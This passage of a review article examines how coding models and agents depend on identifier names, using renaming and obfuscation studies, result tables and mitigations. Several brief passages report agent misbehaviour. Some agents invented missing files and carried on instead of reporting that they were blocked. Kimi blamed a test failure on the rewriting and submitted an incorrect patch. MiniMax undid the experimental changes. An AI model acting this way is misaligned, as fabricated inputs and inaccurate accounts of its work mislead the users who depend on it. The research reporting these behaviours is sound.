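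The clearest saving was in a project where the clean version split two functions of several hundred lines into named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. But names were only one of many differences between the versions, and the agent used more tokens on the clean code in 11 of the 27 tasks designed to show an effect. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells software for finding messy code and so has an interest in showing that clean code helps, but they found no improvement in the pass rate.

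### Memory, knowledge or misleading names

Chen and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that benchmark scores partly reflect memory. Before the main experiment, they tested for memory directly. Human experts showed a model each issue a little at a time, without the repository, and checked whether its answers contained details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed some such recall on more than 65% of the issues, and on more than 18% it produced parts of the actual fix or its tests. The second figure is stronger evidence of memory, because someone who knows Django well could guess the right file from half a bug report, but not the exact lines of the patch.

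Renaming might also lower scores simply by making the work harder. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release, with all four levels on:

| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 17.27% | 17.27% |
| Actions | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Input tokens | 143,626 | 175,232 |

The model solved 19 issues both with and without the disguise. With it, the model took 8% more actions and used 22% more input tokens, compared with increases of 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the issues themselves harder.

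The unchanged pass rate is weaker support for this than it looks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes. Chance could hide the same proportional loss here, which would be four or five of the 19 solved issues. If ten borderline issues changed outcome at random between two runs, the difference in the number solved would have a standard deviation of about three. A model that solves only one issue in six is also probably solving the easy ones, where the code is easy to find whatever the names are.

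I find the difference in effort more convincing. If the new names were just awkward to work with, they should have led to about as many extra actions in the newer tasks, but there the extra actions nearly disappeared. Chen and colleagues add that effort rose more in old and widely used repositories, which are more likely to be in a model's training data. But the comparison with newer tasks covers only one model and uses a different set of projects, and the newer issues may differ in other ways that affect how much searching they need.

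Even if familiarity is the cause, the model may have memorized the particular fix, which would make its benchmark score misleading, or it may have learned enough about Django to go straight to the right folder, as an experienced Django programmer would. That general knowledge is real and useful for work on Django, but it doesn't help with a company's private code, where users can expect the agent to search for longer. Renaming removes both advantages, so the drop in Pass@1 doesn't measure how much each contributed.

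The new names are real words, so they can mislead. `storage_engine` is a fair description of a folder called `db`, but `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting to a reader who is looking for database queries. This is less drastic than the exchange of `len` and `print`, which gave familiar names new definitions. A disguised repository therefore mixes good synonyms with misleading names, and misleading names did more harm than anonymous ones in most of the Face/Off tests. A version of Level 2 with names like `class1`, or one in which people had checked that every new name fits, would help to separate the effect of losing familiar names from the effect of false ones.

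The translator may also let agents use some familiar names. If an agent types `QuerySet` from memory and the translator passes the word on unchanged, the search will succeed in the original files. In that case the experiment would understate how much agents depend on familiar names.

### Old names in new code

After a coding agent finds the relevant code, it also has to write the project's names correctly. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, studied what happens when those names differ from the ones a model remembers. They hid Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking the structure of data, behind a layer that renamed its parts. For example, `BaseModel` became `RexBase`.

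In one experiment, they renamed 5, 10 or all 19 of a set of Pydantic's names and looked at how the model wrote each one. They sorted the results into four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model writes for `RexBase`, formerly `BaseModel` |
|---|---|
| Correct | Only `RexBase` |
| Stale | Only `BaseModel` |
| Mixed | `RexBase` in some places and `BaseModel` in others |
| Invented | A name from neither set, such as `RexModel` |

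The shares changed as the number of renamed symbols grew, over 52 trials:

| Names changed | Correct | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% |

Mohammadi and colleagues don't report the share of stale names. Invented names appeared only when more than five names had changed, so if every name falls under one of the four outcomes, about 62% were stale with five changes. Stale and invented names together made up 47% with 10 changes and 43% with 19. They interpret this to mean that the model's memory overrides the new names when few have changed, and that the model starts to mix remembered and new names as more change.

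The number of changes wasn't the only thing that varied between trials. In some trials, the researchers first renamed the most central parts of the library, whose names a model has seen most often. A high stale share with five changes could therefore partly reflect which names were changed. The paper also doesn't say which models the researchers tested.

A pass rate would show almost none of this. Python stops when a program tries to import a name that doesn't exist, so every test that needs the file fails. A draft with 18 of the 19 names right and one stale could score zero, the same as a draft with all 19 wrong, even though the first needs only one correction. Stale and invented names would also score the same, although they need different fixes. A stale name is easy to find because its old spelling is known in advance, while an invented name could be anything.

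An agent that can run its code will normally notice a failed import and fix it. Mohammadi and colleagues mention that heavily renamed programs often failed on imports, so the shares they report probably describe first drafts better than the finished work of an agent with tests. They also ran a few trials with full agents on a Pydantic upgrade, but too few to be useful. Claude Code succeeded in one of six trials with the original names and none of three with the new ones. Codex succeeded in two of six with the original names and two of three with the new ones.

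In a related experiment, models had to carry out the upgrade from memory, without files or tools. With Pydantic's real names, 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests. With the new names, 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, passed the same 24. Most of that loss is due to missing information, since the models could not look up the new names. The tests they still passed were about ordinary application code, and the ones they failed depended on the renamed parts of the library.

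Agents run into a similar difficulty when the task is to rename something. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to rename functions used in up to six files, and missing one call leaves the old name in the code. Code editors use a program called a language server to find every reference to a name, but the server in the study returned only the definition until the files that used the name had been opened, and it ignores comments by design. A text search also finds the name in comments, but it matches any unrelated variable with the same spelling too.

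When the information an agent needs is nowhere in the repository, some agents make it up. Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents after deleting the files that held certain required values. In all eight runs, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked. GPT-5 in Codex never reported this and carried on with the task every time. Claude Haiku reported the problem in one of its eight runs and created the missing file itself in three.

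## How models and agents differ

When a repository lacked a required value, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked, while GPT-5 carried on. The evidence on such differences is only partly useful for choosing a model that copes well with bad names and incomplete requests. Models that reason at length before answering cope much better with uninformative names than models that answer at once. However, larger models are not reliably less sensitive to renaming, and the effect of renaming on a given model can change with the scaffold.

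### Larger models and models trained on code

Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, showed 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 a Python program and an input, and asked what the program returns. They used 800 short artificial programs from a benchmark called CRUXEval and 479 LiveCodeBench questions about people's solutions to LeetCode problems. They then changed the programs in ways that leave the answer the same:

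- Structural changes replaced names with placeholders, rewrote conditions in a roundabout form, added code that never runs, or did all three.
- Misleading text took the form of comments that contradict the code, print statements with similar messages, or a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

When the models had to answer immediately, placeholder names lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench. They lowered it by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, probably because its functions are already all named `f`. Misleading text had a larger effect. Across both benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 points with false comments, 13.3 with misleading print statements and 11.1 with wrong hints.

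Lam and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, except in the Gemini family. Their combined measure gives half its weight to the three structural changes together and half to misleading text. For renaming alone, the trend mostly disappears. This table shows how much of its original score each model lost, in percent, with the smallest model in each family first:

| Models | Combined measure | Renaming only, LiveCodeBench |
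|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | 23, 20, 16 | 12, 3, 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 38, 30, 24, 23 | 17, 20, 18, 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 28, 18 | 18, 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet | 27, 20 | 16, 23 |

The three models with the highest original LiveCodeBench scores (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) also lost the most to renaming, between 16 and 18 points each. No other model lost more than 11. The three may have made better use of the function names, or they may have remembered more of the LeetCode solutions. Either would raise a model's original score and make it drop further after renaming.

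Extra training on code doesn't clearly help either. In *The Code Barrier*, Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to describe and restore obfuscated Java programs. The general-purpose models were more resilient than the code-specialised ones, but they included GPT-4o, which is probably far larger than any of the code models and also wrote most of the reference descriptions. In CodeCrash, two Qwen2.5 models of the same size that differ mainly in their training on code lost nearly the same amount on the combined measure, 22% for the code version and 24% for the general one.

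### Models that reason before answering

In CodeCrash, working step by step helped most of the 17 models and reduced their average loss from 23.2% to 13.8%. The loss fell most for wrong hints, from 20% to 6%. It fell least for print statements, from 24% to 20%, because models tended to copy the printed messages into their reasoning.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length, one of them at two levels of effort. These are the LiveCodeBench results, with the changes in points:

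| Model | Original score | All structural changes | False comments | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 |

The reasoning models lost almost no points from the structural changes, while the ordinary models lost an average of 15.5 points when they answered immediately. Lam and colleagues didn't test renaming alone on the reasoning models, but the structural changes included renaming, so its effect was probably small too.

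Wrong hints affected the reasoning models differently. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini gave 136 more wrong answers out of 479, while DeepSeek-R1 gave three more. Increasing o3-mini's effort reduced its losses from false comments but increased its losses from hints. QwQ-32B kept nearly all its accuracy but wrote more than twice as much, and on four questions it produced over 32,000 tokens. On one of these, it reached the right answer early, but the hint led it to recalculate many times, and it ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

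A small experiment from 2025 also suggests that reasoning changes how models use names. *Obfuscation Improves AI Code Comprehension?!* reports that, on a program that approximates π, single-letter names made the models without reasoning less accurate but made most of the reasoning models more accurate. The author tested Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on and off, so it was in both groups. The experiment used only this one program.

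Newer models are not always more robust to changes in how a program is written. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested models on CRUXEval programs rewritten without changing their meaning. Most models did slightly worse than on the originals, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse. The loss of descriptive function names can't explain this, because CRUXEval's functions don't have them. The paper also tested prompts designed to help with programs that stop with an error. These prompts improved the other models' scores on the original benchmark but lowered GPT-5.2's.

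A model can also be robust to one kind of change and fragile under another. QwQ-32B lost less than a point when Lam and colleagues replaced names and added useless code, but it got only 7% of the programs right when Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of familiar operators.

### Seven small models and fifty students

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen compared small models with student programmers on five versions of the same 20 functions:

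- L0 is the original code.
- L1 has meaningless names.
- L1b has misleading names.
- L2 keeps the original names but changes the control flow, which determines the order in which the steps run.
- L3 combines the changes of L1 and L2.

In Python, L2 cuts a function into numbered pieces and puts them inside a loop, which uses a counter to decide which piece runs next. Applied to `count_overdue`, it might give this:

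```python
def count_overdue(due_dates, today):
    state = 0
    while state < 3:
        if state == 0:
            total = 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            for due_date in due_dates:
                if due_date < today:
                    total += 1
            state = 2
        elif state == 2:
            return total
```

The result is the same, but the reader has to keep track of `state` to see the order in which the code runs. In JavaScript, L2 also replaced operators with calls to small helper functions (`i < n` became `op.lt(i, n)`), so L2 isn't quite the same change in the two languages.

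The table shows the percentage of outputs that each group predicted correctly. The models' scores are averages over many different prompts.

| | L0 | L1 | L1b | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
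| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |

Misleading names lowered the scores of the two best models much more than those of the students. Changing the control flow had about the same effect on both groups, lowering the models' scores by seven points and the students' by six.

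Four models scored highest on L1, the mildest obfuscation, although DeepSeek-Coder did equally well on L1b. The DeepSeek-R1 model and CodeLlama gained less than one point over their scores on the original code. Llama gained nearly eight points, but two or three functions could account for the whole gain. It came entirely from JavaScript, where Llama's score rose from 10% to 30%, while its Python score fell from 21% to 16%.

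The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. Phi-4-mini got none of the original functions right with the basic prompt. When the prompt asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example, Phi-4-mini got 65% right, matching the DeepSeek-R1 model on the same prompt. Its average of 6% is therefore a poor measure of what it can do.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also checked whether the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for models. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for both groups and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and at most 0.10 for the other three. Programmers may therefore find the reasoning models' mistakes somewhat easier to anticipate, but correlations of this size leave most of the differences between tasks unexplained. Phi-4-mini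 had the highest correlation, but its answers were nearly always wrong.

### Random rewrites of a repository

All of these experiments used short programs. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on whole repositories. They ran each of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) in two scaffolds, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. Mini-swe-agent is the simple scaffold that SchrodingerRepo also used. OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and lets the main agent hand work to helper agents.

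Of the 54 tasks, 28 came from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with 731 tasks. Combining the four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks gives 16 configurations.

To produce altered repositories, Mahmud and colleagues wrote a small programming language called VDL, short for Variant Distribution Language. A VDL program describes a random process for rewriting code, and each run of it gives a different version of the repository. The program in this study worked roughly as follows:

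1. It chose three of 14 behaviour-preserving rewrites at random.
2. For each rewrite, it drew a probability between 0 and 1 and included each source file with that probability. It always included the files that the official fix changes.
3. It rewrote 70% of the suitable places in each of those files.

Many of the rewrites change how code is arranged, such as by swapping the two branches of an `if` statement or splitting a piece of text in two. Others add code that does nothing. Two of them add decoys, such as a useless method named after a word in the issue. Only one of the 14 rewrites renames anything. It replaces the names of some local variables with synonyms or random names, but doesn't rename functions or parameters. Any given version had a 3 in 14 chance of including this rewrite, so the study provides much more evidence about unfamiliar code in general than about names.

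Rewriting a whole repository safely is difficult. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is harmless for numbers but not for text, and Python code often doesn't specify which type a variable holds. Mahmud and colleagues skipped places where they couldn't establish that a rewrite was safe. They also tested each rewrite on three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before.

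### Estimating the drop

For each task and configuration, the agent ran 20 times on the original repository as a baseline and once on each of 20 random versions. The estimated drop is the share of successful runs on the original minus the share on the versions. If an agent succeeded 18 times on the original and 15 times on the versions, the drop would be 18/20 − 15/20, or 15 percentage points. Mahmud and colleagues averaged the drops over the tasks in each configuration.

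It may seem careless to run the agent only once on each version. But for a fixed number of runs, this gives the most precise average. Suppose there are R runs in total, with K runs on each version. The variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

where σ² measures how much the chance of success differs between versions, and ν is the average variance of a single run on a given version. A larger K only increases the total.

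For example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the versions of a task and 50% of the time on the rest. Then the variance between versions, σ², is 0.04, and the average variance within a version, ν, is 0.17. One run on each of 20 versions estimates the agent's average success rate with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Five runs on each of four versions give a standard deviation of about 14 points, because a sample of four versions is more likely than a sample of 20 to be unusually easy or hard overall.

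### Small drops and changing ranks

The agents solved fewer tasks after rewriting in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points. The table shows the original success rates (in percent) and the drops (in points), averaged over the four models.

| Scaffold | Verified: original | Verified: drop | Pro: original | Pro: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
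| mini-swe-agent | 89.1 | 1.3 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | 81.2 | 1.7 | 79.3 | 3.7 |

The average drop over all 16 configurations was about two points. The simpler scaffold lost less on both benchmarks, even though OpenCode solved more of the original Pro tasks. But the two scaffolds' drops on Verified differed by less than half a point, and the study didn't test which features of the scaffolds mattered.

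No model was the most robust in every setting. On Verified, Qwen lost only 0.2 points in mini-swe-agent, the smallest drop of any model, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, the largest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop overall, 6.7 points on Pro in mini-swe-agent, but it lost less than the other three models on the same tasks in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged robustness frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase.

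That warning is sensible for anyone choosing an agent, but chance probably explains part of the reshuffling. Ten of the 16 drops were too small to distinguish from zero, and even four equally robust models would change places from one test to the next. Chance alone would normally produce far fewer than six significant drops, so the rewriting probably had some effect, but it is much less certain which models it affected most.

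Three of the 26 Pro tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop. The average drop across the other 23 was only about 2.5 points. Mahmud and colleagues had also selected tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve, so its score had more room to fall.

The significance tests also rely on approximations. Mahmud and colleagues note that a stricter method, valid for any number of runs, would rule out chance only for drops of more than seven or eight points. None of the 16 drops was that large. Even the approximate results apply only to these 54 tasks.

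The models' ranking by tasks solved hardly changed, however, so an ordinary leaderboard would have shown almost no sign of the rewriting. Only MiniMax and Qwen swapped places, in OpenCode on Pro, where they had started 0.2 points apart.

Other evidence suggests that the scaffold matters. In *NameTrap* (2026), the effect of renamed code on the same Qwen model varied widely across six coding agents.

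### Extra cost and odd behaviour

Costs rose more consistently than failures. Among the runs that solved a Verified task, the average cost was higher after rewriting in all eight configurations, by up to 23%. The number of steps never rose by more than 10%. Costs rose mostly because agents read more text at each step, and part of that is due to the inserted code. On Pro, the cost rose clearly in OpenCode but hardly changed in mini-swe-agent. These increases are much smaller than in SchrodingerRepo, where renaming a whole project more than doubled the number of tokens.

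Opus 4.5 behaved unusually in mini-swe-agent on Verified. It took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten tasks but wrote more than twice as much in each step, so its total cost still rose by 4%. Counting only steps would have suggested that the tasks had become easier.

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely and found several kinds of trouble:

- MiniMax looked at the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and undid it.
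- Opus searched for a word from the issue and found several decoys that contained it.
- Opus also tidied up rewritten code while fixing the bug, which made its patch larger and riskier.
- Kimi blamed a failed test on a piece of text that the rewriting had split in two. It concluded that its own change was fine and submitted an incorrect patch.

An agent can reasonably undo the rewriting, but this spoils the experiment because the agent then works on the original code. Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files received decoys for this reason. They also chose most of the 20 runs because something in them looked unusual, so these examples don't show how common each problem is.

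One issue asked for a change that broke an existing test but also told the agent not to alter any tests. Qwen, Kimi and Opus went back and forth between changing the code and rereading the issue. In a successful run, the agent saw the same test fail but kept its change. Results on this task may therefore have varied more because of the conflicting instructions than because of the rewritten code.

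### Why rankings don't carry over between studies

Two studies of the same kind of task can rank model families in opposite orders. On LiveCodeBench output prediction with placeholder names, DeepSeek V3 lost 16 points in CodeCrash, while none of the Llama models lost more than five. In *When Names Disappear*, DeepSeek V3 lost less than one point and Llama 4 Maverick lost 15. The studies used different questions and different generations of Llama models. Their prompts also differed. The CodeCrash figures are for immediate answers, while *When Names Disappear* asked models to simulate the program step by step.

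The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two models on writing checks for chip designs. Renaming raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points and lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by 1.0, but DeepSeek also got a larger share of its previously correct answers wrong, 19.5% compared with 10.2% for Qwen. When unnecessary brackets were added, those shares were 27.0% and 21.8%, so both models were sensitive to more than names.

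The table below lists the main failures and the models in which researchers observed them. It can't be used to rank the models, because a model missing from a row may never have been tested for that failure.

| Failure | Test | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Following a false name | Choosing between two descriptions (Face/Off) | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
| Following a false name | Predicting outputs (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SmolLM3-3B |
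| Keeping a false name | Restoring obfuscated code (Guzmán Lorenzo) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Recalling a known solution | Old outputs for new inputs (*When Names Disappear*) | GPT-4o; weaker evidence for Llama 4 Maverick |
| Recalling a known solution | A new problem resembling a famous one (Sendyka and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini |
| Silent guessing | Tasks with missing facts and someone to ask (Trinh and colleagues) | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
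| Stale symbols | Using a library with new names (Mohammadi and colleagues) | The paper doesn't name them |
| Longer search | Issues in disguised repositories (SchrodingerRepo) | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |

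## Ways to detect and reduce the problem

One correct program doesn't show whether the model relied on the variable names, but a user can find out by changing them, asking again and running the same tests.

### A renaming test

Suppose a user wants a model to change `count_overdue` so that it skips loans the borrower has renewed, and already has tests for the new behaviour. The renaming test works like this:

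1. Make several copies of the code, each with different names, using a tool that renames consistently. Keep a list of the old and new names. If the request mentions a renamed function, change the name there too.
2. Ask the model for the change once per copy, in a new session each time.
3. Translate the names in each answer back to the old ones.
4. Run the same tests on every program.
5. Repeat the request many times with the original code, and test those programs too.

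Restoring the original names can introduce a bug. If the tool renamed `total` to `var2` and the model then added its own variable called `total`, changing `var2` back gives two variables the same name. The user can avoid this by first renaming the variables the model added to unused names, or by keeping the tool's names if the tests call the function by its new name, as they do in Face/Off.

Running the model several times on the original code shows how often it fails by chance. For the renamed code, running it once on each of many copies gives a more precise average than running it many times on each of a few, as Mahmud and colleagues showed for random rewrites.

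These are invented results:

| Names | Copies | Runs | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Anonymous | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Misleading | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Misleading names hurt the model's performance here, though it can do without helpful ones. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 and 2 less than 1% of the time. If seven of the misleading copies had passed, the result would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce at least as large a gap between them and the original about one time in five.

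Shen and colleagues describe misleading names as a stress test, not an estimate of how common such names are in real code. For everyday work, comparing original names with anonymous ones is more useful. If a model succeeds more often on an old project with anonymous names than with the original ones, the original names are probably misleading it and need correcting.

A user without tests can run several programs generated from the same request on the same inputs and compare their results. If the request allows only one correct behaviour, any difference in the results means that at least one program is wrong.

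Agreement is weaker evidence, because every program may contain the same error. Suppose the library counts a loan due today as overdue, but the request doesn't define "overdue". All 40 programs might use `<`, agree on every input, and be wrong. Renaming can't reveal this error because the request is equally vague in every copy. Richter and Papadakis found many cases, without renaming, in which ten programs behaved identically and were all wrong.

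### Warnings, examples and further training

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, separately and together. One added examples of renamed code with correct answers. The other warned the model that the names might have been altered and told it to replace them with anonymous ones before answering.

The prompt changes helped in several cases and had little effect on code with its original names. But even with the best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower on misleading names than they had on anonymous names without the changes. Judging by the summarization scores, the prompts therefore recovered less than 37% of GPT-3.5-turbo's loss and less than 26% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's.

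This suggests that a user who distrusts the names should rename them with a tool instead of asking the model to do it. A tool removes every false name, while a model that has read them may still be influenced by them. But a tool also removes any true names, and Shen and colleagues say their results don't establish anonymous names as a general safeguard.

They also fine-tuned three small models, training them further on the single task of summarizing code. The training code had its original names, anonymous names or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the models' ROUGE-L scores, which measure similarity of wording.

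| Model and training code | Tested on original names | Tested on anonymous names | Tested on misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5, anonymous | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5, mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| CodeBERT, original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT, anonymous | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT, mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
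| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, anonymous | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training CodeT5 on code with anonymized names raised its score on code with misleading names by 3.3 points and lowered its score on ordinary code by 1.8 points. If all code had either its original names or misleading ones, this training would raise the average score only when more than about a third of the code had misleading names, which is probably a far larger share than in most projects.

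Mixed training seems to be the better compromise. It improved performance on anonymous code about as much as fully anonymous training did, and it reduced performance on ordinary code less. But it helped much less against false names, perhaps because relying on names still helped the model on half of the training code.

### Restoring names first

Another approach is to have a model replace meaningless names with good ones before the main task. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*. They obfuscated short C++, Go, Java and JavaScript programs in five ways, two of which replaced names. Seven models then translated the programs into Python, both directly and after restoring the code themselves.

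The table shows Pass@1 in percent. "Rescued" is the share of programs broken by obfuscation that passed after restoration. "Broken" is the share that had survived obfuscation but failed after restoration. Both shares cover only programs that the model could translate from the original code.

| Model | Original code | Obfuscated | Restored first | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 69.8 | 8.4 |
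| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 60.7 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 27.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 32.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 95.2 |

Restoring first lowered the score of every model except Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. With GPT-4.1, it rescued 70% of the programs that direct translation got wrong and broke 8.4% of those it got right. Wen and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first and call the result a strongly positive net effect, but the two groups differ greatly in size. Out of 1,000 programs, GPT-4.1 would translate 900 correctly without restoring and fail on 100. Restoring first would then rescue at most 70 programs and could break up to 76.

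Restoring the code also did not help when only the names had changed. In Java, the seven models averaged 58.2% on code with names like `v0` and 54.0% after the code was restored. With random names, the averages were 56.6% and 54.3%. Renaming had not lowered the average to begin with, since it was 54.1% for the original Java code. Names may have mattered little here because the models' input also included the HumanEval prompt.

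Wen and colleagues recommend translating the obfuscated code directly, testing the result, and restoring the code only if the tests fail. The translation of the restored code must then pass the same tests. This is sensible, but some of the programs that passed after restoration would probably have passed on a second attempt without it, and the study doesn't compare the two.

### How a restored name can be wrong

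In one case from Wen and colleagues, the model changed what the program did while restoring the names. The original Java code added up the numbers in an array. When the model renamed the loop counter, it also changed the loop's limit from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`, so the program skipped the last number. For 3, 8 and 12 it would return 11 instead of 23. A user can prevent this kind of error by having the model only suggest names and letting a renaming tool apply them.

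That doesn't help if the suggested name is false. The anonymous version of `count_overdue` counts the items smaller than its second argument. A model could reasonably name it `count_failing(scores, pass_mark)`, since nothing in the code rules that out. The next model to edit the function would then be given a clear but false name, and in most of the Face/Off tests such names did more harm than names like `func0`.

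Models rarely recover the exact original names in obfuscated code. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues obfuscated 51 recent Java projects and tested three models on them (*More Context, Mixed Results*, November 2026). In one task, the models had to find which names in a method were obfuscated. In the other, they were told which names to replace and had to suggest the originals. The best model at suggesting names, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recovered only 16.4% of them exactly.

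Exact matching is a harsh standard because programmers often choose different names for the same thing. In one example, another model suggested `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, names that would mislead few readers. Queyrut and colleagues also measured similarity in meaning, but a similarity score doesn't show whether a name would mislead a programmer. They also didn't test whether the restored names help a model write code.

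Giving DeepSeek the whole class instead of just the method raised its share of exact names from 9.9% to 15.8%. But its F1 score for finding obfuscated names fell by 16 to 20 points, depending on the obfuscation tool. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the obfuscated names and rarely flags others. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the extra code distracted the model, but they didn't establish the cause.

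When DeepSeek could choose what to look up, its score for finding obfuscated names rose to between 87% and 92%, but it recovered only 12.1% of the names exactly, fewer than when it was given the whole class. A tool for restoring names might therefore need to give the model different context for finding obfuscated names than for recovering the originals.

Mistakes in flagging identifiers also make the suggested names less accurate. When the other two models, Qwen and OLMo, suggested names for identifiers they had flagged themselves, they lost about half of their exact matches.

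### Steering attention towards the logic

Rong and colleagues tried to make a model rely less on names without retraining it or changing its input. Their method, CodeSteer, adjusts the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text. It works in three steps:

1. A program analyses the code and finds the parts that the input can affect and that can affect the output. It adds the conditions that decide whether those parts run.
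2. It gives each token in the code a relevance value, p, which is higher for tokens in these parts.
3. While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer multiplies each token's attention by (p + ε)^β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the effect, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose a model gives 60% of its attention to a function's name and 40% to a loop condition, and their relevance values are 0.2 and 0.8. If β is 0.5 and ε is small enough to ignore, the loop condition's attention doubles relative to the name's, so the name now gets 43% and the condition 57%. CodeSteer makes this change only in some of the model's later layers, and in about a quarter of the attention heads (the separate units that calculate attention) in those layers.

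The binomial-coefficient program shows what the method is meant to do. The obfuscated version contains several counters that never affect the printed number, so the analysis leaves them out. The analysis keeps the loop, the comparison that decides how often the loop runs, and the variable `res`, which holds the result. Rong and colleagues use this program to motivate CodeSteer, not to test it; the model had already answered correctly without steering.

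In the main experiment, models had to classify a statement about a Java program's result as true or false. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers. The obfuscated scores are averages over four kinds of change, including renaming.

| Model | HumanEval: original | HumanEval: obfuscated | HumanEval: steered | CRUXEval: original | CRUXEval: obfuscated | CRUXEval: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
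| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 79.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.6 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
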